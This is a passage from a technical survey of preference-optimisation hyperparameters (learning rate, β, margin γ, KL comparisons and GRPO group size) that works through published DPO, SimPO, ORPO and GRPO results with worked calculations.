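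$$m_t = b_1 m_{t-1} + (1-b_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = b_2 v_{t-1} + (1-b_2)\,g_t^2$$

The first tracks the gradient's recent direction and the second its recent squared size. The weight then changes by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + w\,\theta_t\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks the weights slightly and matters little in short runs at low rates.

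If a weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step, then $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both 0.001, their ratio is 1, and the weight moves by $\eta$. If the gradient is 10 at every step, the weight also moves by $\eta$. If the sign keeps flipping, $\hat m$ stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. A surge in the gradient can briefly push the ratio above 1, but a weight usually moves by at most about $\eta$ in one step. The learning rate times the number of steps is therefore a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move.

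In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one pass through about 209,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, or about 1,630 steps. The learning rate rose for the first tenth of the run and then fell linearly to zero, so it averaged half its peak. With a peak of $2\times10^{-6}$, each weight can move about 0.0016 over the run, and with a peak of $10^{-5}$, about 0.008.

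More data at the same batch size means more training steps, so learning rate and dataset size partly substitute for each other. *Olmo 3* (2025) sweeps the two together for DPO and reports that performance rises to a task-dependent optimum, then falls with further training. The final settings were a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with 260,000 preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, and $8\times10^{-8}$ with 150,000 pairs for the Thinking model of the same size.

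Multiplying the whole loss by 100 leaves AdamW's steps almost unchanged as long as the gradients stay well above $\epsilon$, because the factor appears in both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ and cancels. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) notes that $\beta$ multiplies the gradient in most versions of DPO, and concludes that lowering $\beta$ also shrinks the updates. That follows directly for plain gradient descent, but AdamW cancels this factor too, which leaves mainly the effect of $\beta$ inside the sigmoid.

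Under AdamW, a change in the gradient's size during a run still changes the size of the updates. With the usual settings ($b_1 = 0.9$, $b_2 = 0.999$), the average of the gradient covers roughly the last 10 steps and the average of its square covers roughly the last 1,000, which can be an entire DPO run. Suppose a steady gradient drops to a tenth of its size halfway through 1,000 steps. The ratio of the first average to the square root of the second soon falls from 1 to about 0.1, and by the end of the run it has recovered only to 0.16. The weights therefore change more slowly once the loss flattens, and different losses flatten at very different points.

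### When each loss stops pushing

The table is for a preferred and a rejected response of 100 tokens each, with equal probability under the reference policy. The gap is the difference between their log-probabilities under the trained policy. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap measures how strongly training pushes the two responses apart. The table gives this slope as a share of its value at a gap of zero, with $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and IPO, and $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$ for SimPO.

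| Gap | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 100% | 76% | 54% | 9% | about 0 |
| IPO | 100% | 0 | −100% | −500% | −1,900% |
| SimPO | 100% | 97% | 95% | 82% | 31% |

DPO's push to widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses weakens as the gap grows, but never reaches zero. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) treat this weakening as a defect and adjust the loss during training to hold the push near a chosen level. They report better scores than DPO on three test sets. IPO's push disappears at a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$, and reverses beyond it, so a run that overshoots moves back toward the target. With a high learning rate, the run may keep overshooting in both directions.

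SimPO doesn't stop pushing the two responses apart when it reaches its margin, where the push is still 62% of its starting value. Because SimPO averages over tokens, a margin of 1.4 with $\beta = 2.5$ corresponds to a gap of 56 between these two responses. At that gap, DPO's push is almost zero. How far SimPO moves the model in a short run therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) list a small learning rate as the first reason their models stay close to the starting model without a KL penalty.

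GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so its advantages do not shrink as the rewards improve. Two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 1. The advantages are all zero only when every response in the group earns the same reward. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within one batch, but the limit resets with the next batch.

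With a shared learning rate, each weight can move at most about the same distance under every algorithm, but how far it actually moves depends on the algorithm. A rate that gets DPO to the flat part of its loss may move the weights too far under SimPO, or may be too low for an algorithm whose penalty makes larger steps safe.

### Learning rates in the SimPO paper

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other offline methods. In an appendix they write that the best learning rate differs between methods and greatly affects the scores, and that earlier papers may have reported weak baselines because they tuned too little. They searched the same four rates for every method: $3\times10^{-7}$, $5\times10^{-7}$, $6\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. These are the values they chose for SimPO:

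| Starting model | Learning rate | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | $6\times10^{-7}$ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | $10^{-6}$ | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The highest learning rate in the range is little more than three times the lowest. Two of the four chosen rates are at the ends of the range, so Mistral-Base might have done better with a lower rate and Llama-3-Instruct with a higher one.

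The search was also larger for SimPO than for DPO, with 48 configurations against 12 if Meng and colleagues tried every listed combination. Picking the best of 48 scores rather than the best of 12 should raise SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 result by less than one point through luck alone. That is too little to explain SimPO's lead over DPO, which was 3.8 to 6.4 points after a correction for answer length, although the extra trials may also have found a configuration that really was better.

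A follow-up experiment with Llama-3-Instruct shows how much SimPO's results depended on the learning rate. After users complained that the released SimPO model had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower rates. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates corrected for response length, GSM tests grade-school mathematics, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

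| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO at $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO at $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO at $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Their DPO model in the same setting scored 48.2 on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO beats it by 5.5 points at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but loses by 3.6 at $5\times10^{-7}$, and both rates are in the range they searched. The higher rate also lowers the GSM score by about 20 points. A researcher who tuned on mathematics would have picked a lower rate and ended up with a SimPO model that loses to DPO at chat.

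### A recommended rate that ruined a model

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response, and its original paper recommends a learning rate of $8\times10^{-6}$. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) used ORPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,097 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Before this training, the model solved 76.1% of the grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K test set. Afterwards, it solved 45.6% with a learning rate of $8\times10^{-6}$, 68.4% with $2\times10^{-6}$, and 76.9% with $7\times10^{-7}$.

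With 1,319 test problems, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the collapse is real, but the gain at $7\times10^{-7}$ could be chance. Dokmeci and colleagues suggest that large updates disrupt the exact symbol manipulation that mathematics needs. The starting model may also matter, because ORPO combines SFT with preference training and this model had already been instruction-tuned. On MATH, a harder test, the three rates scored between 46.4% and 48.2%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance with 500 problems, so testing on MATH alone would have missed the collapse.

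They then swept lower rates for ORPO, DPO and SimPO on four kinds of preference data. The kinds differ in how the model produced the solutions: by ordinary sampling, with chain-of-thought prompts, by tree search, or by listing several approaches and then following each one. All three algorithms had a run at $5\times10^{-7}$, so the published scores can be used to compare them at a shared rate. Each cell below gives GSM8K accuracy at $5\times10^{-7}$, then the best accuracy in that algorithm's sweep, which also varied $\beta$ and $\gamma$ where the algorithm has them.

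| Preference data | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 76.9 / 77.6 | 76.7 / 77.6 | 78.0 / 80.7 |
| Chain of thought | 77.6 / 77.6 | 76.7 / 77.4 | 77.4 / 77.6 |
| Tree search | 77.0 / 77.8 | 79.0 / 79.0 | 77.9 / 78.0 |
| Several approaches | 81.2 / 81.2 | 76.7 / 77.2 | 83.2 / 83.2 |

ORPO's best result, 79.0% on tree-search data, came at $5\times10^{-7}$, which was a sixteenth of the recommended rate and the highest rate in this sweep. On the other three kinds of data, it did best at $2\times10^{-7}$ or $7\times10^{-8}$. Choosing a sensible order of magnitude mattered much more here than fine adjustment. Separate tuning mostly changed the scores by a point or less, and it did not always narrow the gaps between algorithms. With ordinary sampling, it increased SimPO's lead over DPO from 1.1 points to 3.1.

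Dokmeci and colleagues trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and reported the best one, so the table doesn't show what happened to runs that went on too long. With tree-search data, their best SimPO configuration scored 50.6% on MATH after one epoch, 42.8% after two and 9.8% after three. Between the first and third epochs, DPO fell from 48.2% to 39.2% and ORPO from 49.4% to 48.0%. The differences between the three algorithms were within the noise after about 100 steps but large after about 300.

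### Separate rates in two 2026 comparisons

Dutulescu and colleagues took most settings for their baselines from the original papers or official code. They therefore first trained SimPO at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the highest in Meng and colleagues' range. The model did not learn at that rate, so they switched to $2\times10^{-6}$, the rate they used for DPO, IPO and most of the others. They ran KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, at $10^{-6}$ because higher rates made it worse. They ran TI-DPO, a version of DPO that weights tokens by importance, at $5\times10^{-6}$.

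In the paper that introduced it, GAW-PO ran at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, five times DPO's. GAW-PO is a version of DPO that reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected response when penalising them would also make the preferred response less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, it averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.02. In a separate sweep of $\beta$, both methods ran at $10^{-5}$ and behaved similarly at the larger values, including 0.1. Much of GAW-PO's one-point lead may therefore come from its higher learning rate.

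The same sweep provides stronger evidence for GAW-PO. At $\beta = 0.002$, DPO's performance collapsed, while GAW-PO averaged 47.82, higher than DPO at any $\beta$ tested. Both methods used the same learning rate this time, but DPO's best learning rate also depends on $\beta$, and a lower one might have prevented the collapse.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each method, trying three rates per model. Their method, N-DPO, adds a penalty to a length-normalised version of DPO to keep the combined probability of the two responses near its starting value.

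| Model | Rates tried | Chosen for DPO | Chosen for N-DPO | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | $3\times10^{-8}$, $10^{-7}$, $3\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | $10^{-7}$, $3\times10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | $10^{-7}$, $3\times10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 9.0 | 9.9 |

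N-DPO did best at about three times DPO's learning rate on every model, so testing both at DPO's rate would have put N-DPO at a disadvantage. Its best rate was also the highest one tried each time, so an even higher rate might have improved its results. The gaps between the two methods remained when each was tuned separately, but the listed values give N-DPO 45 configurations and DPO only nine. The scores also vary for reasons other than tuning. N-DPO on Llama scores 25.0 in the main results and 29.4 in an ablation, a difference larger than its lead over DPO.

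### Where the learning rate matters less

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found DPO only mildly sensitive to the learning rate. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Starting from their best SFT model, they ran DPO at learning rates of $5\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$. Accuracy on the development set, the data used for choosing settings, was 89.75% at the lowest rate and 89.61% at the highest. The set has 40,430 pairs, so the difference is about one standard error.

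Several features of the experiment make a flat result likely. The SFT model had already reached 89.87%, which left little to gain, and the learning rates span only a factor of four. The task is also unusually close to SFT, because the preferred response is the correct label, the rejected one is the wrong label, and the loss that Feng and Yang give has no reference policy. With two possible labels, that is ordinary classification with a rescaled score, so DPO mostly continued the earlier training.

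Feng and Yang also report each run's best result on the development set, so a run with a high learning rate can peak early and then deteriorate without lowering its reported score. A best score can conceal much weaker results at other epochs. In Dokmeci and colleagues' runs, SimPO on tree-search data scored 78.0% on GSM8K at its best epoch but averaged 59.7% over all five.

Larger models can also be insensitive to the learning rate. When Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B, learning rates of $6\times10^{-7}$, $8\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ gave AlpacaEval 2 scores of 71.7, 72.4 and 71.0, all above DPO's 67.8. Mathematics and general knowledge scores barely changed. The highest of these rates is less than twice the lowest, but on Llama-3, doubling the rate had changed the chat score by 9 points and the mathematics score by 20. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference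 between the two models but do not identify its cause.

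## The regularisation weight

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as needing no significant hyperparameter tuning. It has fewer settings than PPO, but one of them is β, and DPO collapsed at β = 0.002 in Dutulescu and colleagues' sweep. β is hard to choose partly because a low value leaves the policy freer both to improve and to get worse, and partly because β works differently in each loss, so the same value can constrain one algorithm tightly and another hardly at all.

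### Two responses and one error in the reward model

Suppose a prompt has only two responses, a sound answer and a flattering but false one. The reference policy gives the sound answer 99% of the time. The reward model scores the sound answer 1.0 and mistakenly scores the flattering one 1.3. The exact solution of the shared objective multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by $\exp(0.3/\beta)$.

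| β | Factor on the odds | Share of flattering answers | Average score from the reward model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8% | 1.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.3% | 1.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 17% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 403 | 80% | 1.24 | 3.2 |

Halving β squares the factor, so false answers rise suddenly as β falls. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the share of false answers by 2.5 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the share by 63 points. The reward model's average score rises with each step down the table, so a researcher who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

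The same result would be a success if the reward model were right about the second response. Reward models are right about many responses, but they are likely to err most on those that the reference policy rarely produces. Lowering β from a high value should therefore help at first and then hurt. DPO has no separate reward model, but a mislabelled pair causes similar errors in its implicit reward.

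### What β does in each loss

| Algorithm | Role of β | Effect of halving β | At β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Price of KL divergence, in reward points | Moving away costs half as much | The policy maximises reward alone |
| DPO | Multiplier on the gap between two log-ratios | The push fades at twice the gap | The loss is constant and the gradient is zero |
| IPO | Sets the target gap, $1/(2\beta)$ | The target doubles | The target is infinite |
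| SimPO | Multiplier on the average log-probability per token | The push fades more slowly, and the margin per token doubles | The loss is constant and the gradient is zero |

In PPO, β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of KL divergence. At β = 0.05, each nat of divergence (the unit when the logarithms are natural) lowers the reward by 0.05 points.

In DPO, β determines how quickly the gradient weight on a preference pair shrinks as training separates the two responses. The weight falls to a tenth of its starting value when the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios reaches about $2.94/\beta$, which is 6 at β = 0.5, 29 at β = 0.1 and 589 at β = 0.005. Lambert describes β as setting DPO's KL distance explicitly, which is true of the exact solution. But a short run at β = 0.005 will normally end long before the gap gets near 589, so the learning rate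 and the number of steps determine where the policy stops.

At the same β, IPO stops widening the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses well before DPO does. At very small β, though, the two methods train almost identically under AdamW, because both give all pairs about equal weight in the gradient and AdamW cancels the difference in overall gradient size.

SimPO's β values look far larger than DPO's, mostly because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. Meng and colleagues used 2.0 to 2.5 in their four main settings, and Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 10 for some data in *ξ-DPO*. For two responses of 500 tokens each, SimPO at β = 2.5 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by 2.5/500, or 0.005, which is the same multiplier DPO applies at β = 0.005. A SimPO run at β = 0.1, which appears in one benchmark discussed later, would have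 a multiplier of only 0.0002 on these responses.

Software makes this easy to overlook. *DPO Loss*, a documentation page for the Twinkle training library, shows a single `beta` argument, set to 0.1, for the DPO, hinge, IPO and KTO losses. A user can switch between these losses by changing one word, without changing β.

### Why zero is a special case

DPO restrains the policy least when β is just above zero, but at exactly zero it doesn't train at all. At β = 0, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$ whatever the policy does. The gradient contains β as a factor, so it is zero and AdamW can't scale it up. At β = 0.0001, the gradient is tiny, but AdamW scales the steps back up, and the gradient barely shrinks as the policy learns to favour the preferred responses.

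*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) sweeps β over the same four values, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, for DPO and GRPO. In GRPO, setting β to 0 removes the KL penalty, which is an ordinary choice. With the published DPO loss, it would leave the starting model unchanged, so a DPO run at that setting can learn only if the code uses a different loss. The values 0.5 and 1 aren't equivalent across the two algorithms either, because GRPO weighs its penalty against rewards divided by their spread within a group.

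That study measured the share of outputs with a valid format on test prompts unlike the training data. DPO failed at low β and GRPO did not. The study's explanation is that DPO needs only the gap between the two stored responses to grow, so the preferred response's probability can fall as long as the rejected one's falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has labelled. GRPO samples its own responses, and any format error gets a reward of −1. This is a good reason to expect online training to tolerate a weaker penalty, at least where an automatic check catches the failure. It also means that in a comparison at the same low β, GRPO is much better protected against format errors than DPO.

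### Studies that tuned β for each method

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to teach a simulated student over a whole conversation. Their ordinary RLHF baseline used a reward model. Their method, MTPO, has the policy generate two conversations and uses the probability that a preference model favours one over the other. A variant, MTPO-τ, generates conversations from a mixture of the policy and the reference policy. They tried β values of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 for every algorithm.

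| Algorithm | β chosen | Average preference over multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 0.01 | – |
| MTPO | 0.005 | 56.7% |
| MTPO-τ | 0.0025 | 58.8% |

If all three algorithms had shared a β of 0.01, only RLHF would have run at its chosen setting. The units of the reward could explain some of the difference between the chosen values. Near an even match, a difference of 1 in the Bradley–Terry score used by RLHF changes the probability of winning, which MTPO uses, by about 0.25, so MTPO would need a β about a quarter as large for equally strong regularisation. But Lang and colleagues also normalise the advantages within each batch, which should cancel much of the difference in scale. MTPO-τ samples from a mixture that includes the reference policy, which may also restrain the policy somewhat.

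MTPO-τ's β was the lowest in the range, so a lower one might have done better. Its search also covered up to 18 configurations, from three nonzero mixing coefficients and six values of β, while RLHF's covered six. The standard deviations across pairings of three seeds per method were 5.3 points for MTPO's result and 3.1 for MTPO-τ's, so the small-model evidence for MTPO over RLHF is modest. With a larger model and a stronger judge, MTPO-τ's preference rate over RLHF reached 86%, too large a lead for 12 extra trials to explain.

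Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, found a larger difference between two versions of the same loss. Pre-DPO first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses it as the reference when training the starting model again with DPO. They tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1.0 at a fixed learning rate, then tried other learning rates for the best settings. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the versions that used a DPO model as the reference.

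| Starting model | Best β, DPO | Best β, Pre-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 36.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.005 | 0.2 | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.05 | 52.2 | 53.3 |

A shared β of 0.05 would have suited Pre-DPO on three of the four models and DPO on only one. The gradient suggests why. Pre-DPO gives each pair the weight

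$$\lambda = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_{\text{guide}} - \Delta_\theta]\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, under the guide or under the policy in training. The method is meant to work by giving more weight to pairs that the guide has learned well. If the guide's gap is 20 larger than the policy's, λ is 0.98 at β = 0.2 but 0.525 at β = 0.005, barely different from the 0.5 that ordinary DPO gives every pair at the start. A very small β would switch off the mechanism. The reference has also already moved in the preferred direction, so staying close to it no longer means staying close to the starting model.

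On both base models, DPO did best with a β of 0.005, the lowest value that Pan and colleagues tried. SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points on these models but lost by 2.5 and 0.5 points on the Instruct models, where DPO's best β was between the lowest and highest values tried. Pan and colleagues suggest that SimPO's length normalisation helps more on the base models' data, whose paired responses differ more in length. That may be right, but DPO may also have needed a lower β on the base models, and the published runs don't separate the two explanations.

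An earlier comparison, by Rasul and colleagues at Hugging Face in January 2024, covered low β values even more coarsely. It tested DPO, IPO and KTO on two starting models, with β at 0.01 and then from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rasul and colleagues concluded these methods need careful tuning to reach their potential. Of the DPO values that Pan and colleagues later chose, 0.005 is below the range tested and 0.05 falls between its first two points. Nine of the ten values tested were 0.1 or higher, but Pan and colleagues' DPO optima were all below 0.1.

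Liao and colleagues ran their own sweep on Mistral-7B-Base, scoring the models on MT-Bench, in which a language model marks answers to two-turn questions. DPO did fairly well at β = 0.01 and much worse at every other value tested, in some cases worse than the SFT model it started from. The training curves and validation results on the training distribution looked similar across all settings, so anyone who used them to choose β could have ended up with one of the bad models.

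### β and γ in SimPO

In SimPO, β affects which pairs influence training most. Without the γ term, the slope of the loss is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. The table gives this slope relative to its value at $\Delta = 0$.

| | Wrong order, Δ = −0.5 | Level, Δ = 0 | Right order, Δ = 0.5 |
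|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 146% | 100% | 54% |
| β = 5 | 185% | 100% | 15% |
| β = 10 | 199% | 100% | 1% |

Fan and colleagues describe a filtering effect, in which a large β concentrates training on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and gives almost no weight to those it already ranks correctly by a clear margin. As β grows without limit, SimPO turns into a different algorithm. Fan and colleagues use filtering to explain earlier DPO results from a paper on a method called β-DPO. When the two responses in each pair were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33%. When the responses were far apart, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%. The result of a comparison that fixes β for every algorithm therefore also depends on how the pairs were built.

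The push falls to half its maximum at $\Delta = \gamma/\beta$, so the effect of the margin γ depends on β. Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, at three values of γ, with β = 2 for pairs close in quality and β = 10 for pairs far apart. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is in brackets after each win rate.

| Data | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs, β = 2 | 3.2% (3.0) | 46.9% (1.5) | 49.5% (0.5) |
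| Distant pairs, β = 10 | 31.5% (0.6) | 30.7% (0.3) | 30.2% (0.1) |

They conclude that γ matters much more for close pairs. But the two rows also use different values of β, which alone could produce the pattern. A γ/β ratio of 3 sets a target where the preferred response's tokens are about 20 times as probable, on geometric average, as the rejected response's tokens. The runs on distant pairs used ratios of at most 0.6, where the target is less than twice as probable. Testing both kinds of data at the same ratios would show whether the data or the margin is responsible.

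Liao and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of β. In their MT-Bench runs, changing either β or γ improved SimPO, and γ had the stronger effect. They argue that γ determines where training settles, while β only rescales the gradient. The experiment may well be a fair guide to tuning Mistral, but the argument fails in a simple case. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer one response, 30% prefer the other, and γ is zero. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$, which puts $\Delta$ at 0.42 for β = 2 and at 0.085 for β = 10. With any other fixed γ, the best $\Delta$ is still inversely proportional to β, so β also affects where training settles.

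Both groups propose ways to reduce the tuning. Fan and colleagues divide $\Delta$ by the size of the sum of the two average log-probabilities, which cancels β and leaves one margin to choose. They recommend choosing it from the distribution of gaps before training, around the 90th to 95th percentile for close pairs and the 97th to 99.9th for distant ones. Liao and colleagues compute a margin for each pair from how much the prompt raises the probability of each response. Their formula still needs a minimum and a maximum margin, so there are two numbers to tune instead of one, although the results may depend less on them.

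### Comparing algorithms at equal KL divergence

Since β isn't a common scale, researchers can instead compare the algorithms by how far each trained policy has moved from the starting model. They train models with each algorithm at several settings, saving copies along the way, then plot each copy's quality against its KL divergence from the starting model and compare the curves at the same KL. They can include SimPO on the same chart, because its models also have a KL divergence from the starting model.

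*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) does this with data for summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. For both kinds of algorithm, quality rose and then fell as KL grew, as expected from the two-response example. Online algorithms generally did better at a given KL, and their best result was higher on all four datasets. This is much stronger evidence than a win at one shared β, because it rules out the possibility that the offline algorithms lost only because their KL was too high or too low.

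Using KL divergence as the horizontal axis may still favour online algorithms. Their penalty acts on responses that the policy itself generates, which are the same responses that KL divergence averages over. DPO's loss restrains the policy only through the stored pairs, so the policy can drift on other responses and increase its KL without gaining quality. This is a flaw in DPO if the drift does harm; otherwise, it is a flaw in using KL to compare the algorithms. The difference in peak quality avoids this dispute because it doesn't require the two algorithms to have the same KL.

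KL is also hard to measure accurately. Researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the log-ratios, and a few rare responses can dominate the average. Suppose one response in a thousand has a log-ratio of 200. Such responses contribute 0.2 nats to the true KL, but a sample of 200 responses will include none of them 82% of the time, and a sample that includes one will overstate their contribution fivefold. The log-ratios of DPO's stored pairs can't be used instead, because the policy may no longer give those responses.

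The total KL also grows with response length. A policy that differs from the reference by 0.05 nats per token has a KL of 10 over 200 tokens and 20 over 400. An algorithm that makes answers longer will therefore appear to have moved further from the reference, even if it has changed each token's probabilities no more than the other algorithm has.

Even a perfect estimate of the KL divergence does not show which behaviours the policy has changed. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers to a medical question include a safety warning, and half open with a greeting. One trained policy stops giving answers that include a warning, another stops giving answers that open with a greeting, and both keep their remaining answers in the original proportions. Both have a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but only the first has become dangerous.

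The curves must also measure KL from the same starting model. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) replace PPO's reference policy with the average of two SFT models' weights. They give PPO and SALSA each the β with its highest win rate, which is fairer than using a shared value, and report that the averaged reference allows a larger KL divergence. However, if they measured each method's KL from its own reference, the same KL value would correspond to different distances from the model where training began. SALSA's win rates against PPO ranged from 50.7% to 57.2% across three models and three test sets, so the choice of model from which to measure KL could affect the comparison as much as the choice of method.

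Algorithms compared on an equal-KL chart still need tuning, because each curve joins the best models that the researchers found, and a better learning rate could raise the whole curve.

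## The number of samples per prompt

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and GRPO use several responses to the same prompt to compute a baseline, and more responses make that baseline less noisy. Best-of-n methods select from the responses, so generating more makes the selection stricter.

### A baseline made from other responses

RLOO subtracts from each reward $r_i$ a baseline $b_i$, the average of the other $G-1$ rewards in the group. If rewards for a prompt have variance $s^2$ and the responses are independent, then

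$$\mathrm{Var}(r_i - b_i) = s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{G-1}\right)$$

The 1 comes from the response's own reward and the fraction from noise in the baseline.

| Group size $G$ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline noise, as a share of $s^2$ | 100% | 33% | 14% | 7% | 3% |

Going from two responses to four removes two-thirds of the baseline noise, while going from 16 to 32 barely changes the total.

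GRPO subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of all $G$ responses to the prompt, including that response. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the result equals RLOO's advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, a constant that AdamW mostly cancels.

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, and the effect of this step depends on $G$. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, a pair with one of each always has the same standard deviation, so at $G = 2$ the division only rescales the update. In a larger group, the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all the responses pass or nearly all fail, so the division gives those prompts extra weight. Bay and Yearick estimated this effect from Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With very large groups, problems that the model solves less than 10%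 or more than 90% of the time would supply 24.7% of the gradient, compared with 13.9% without the division. In a simulation with $G = 8$, the shares were 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it. A comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, would therefore test only a difference in the scale of the update at $G = 2$, but at larger $G$ it would also test a difference in how prompts are weighted.

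### Groups without a learning signal

When every response in a group passes, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero. If each response passes with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 90% or 10% | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 99% or 1% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

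On average across Bay and Yearick's mathematics problems, 59% of groups would give no signal at $G = 4$, 44% at $G = 8$ and 32% at $G = 16$. The share also grows during training as the policy learns to solve more of the prompts reliably.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more until it has enough mixed ones. DAPO learned fastest per step in Bay and Yearick's simulation but had to generate 3.5 times as many responses. Comparing the two algorithms after the same number of steps can therefore give DAPO far more data than GRPO.

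Reward model scores rarely tie, so almost every group produces an update. Some of these updates don't help, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also magnifies chance differences in score between equally good answers. Most of the experiments below use pass-or-fail rewards, so their best group sizes may not suit RLHF with a reward model.

### Best-of-n selection

Rank all the responses the reference policy might give by reward, and let $u$ be the share that score below a particular response. For a single sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then

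$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.19, 0.64 and 1.20 nats for $n$ = 2, 4 and 8. The formula assumes that no two responses tie, and ties make the divergence smaller.

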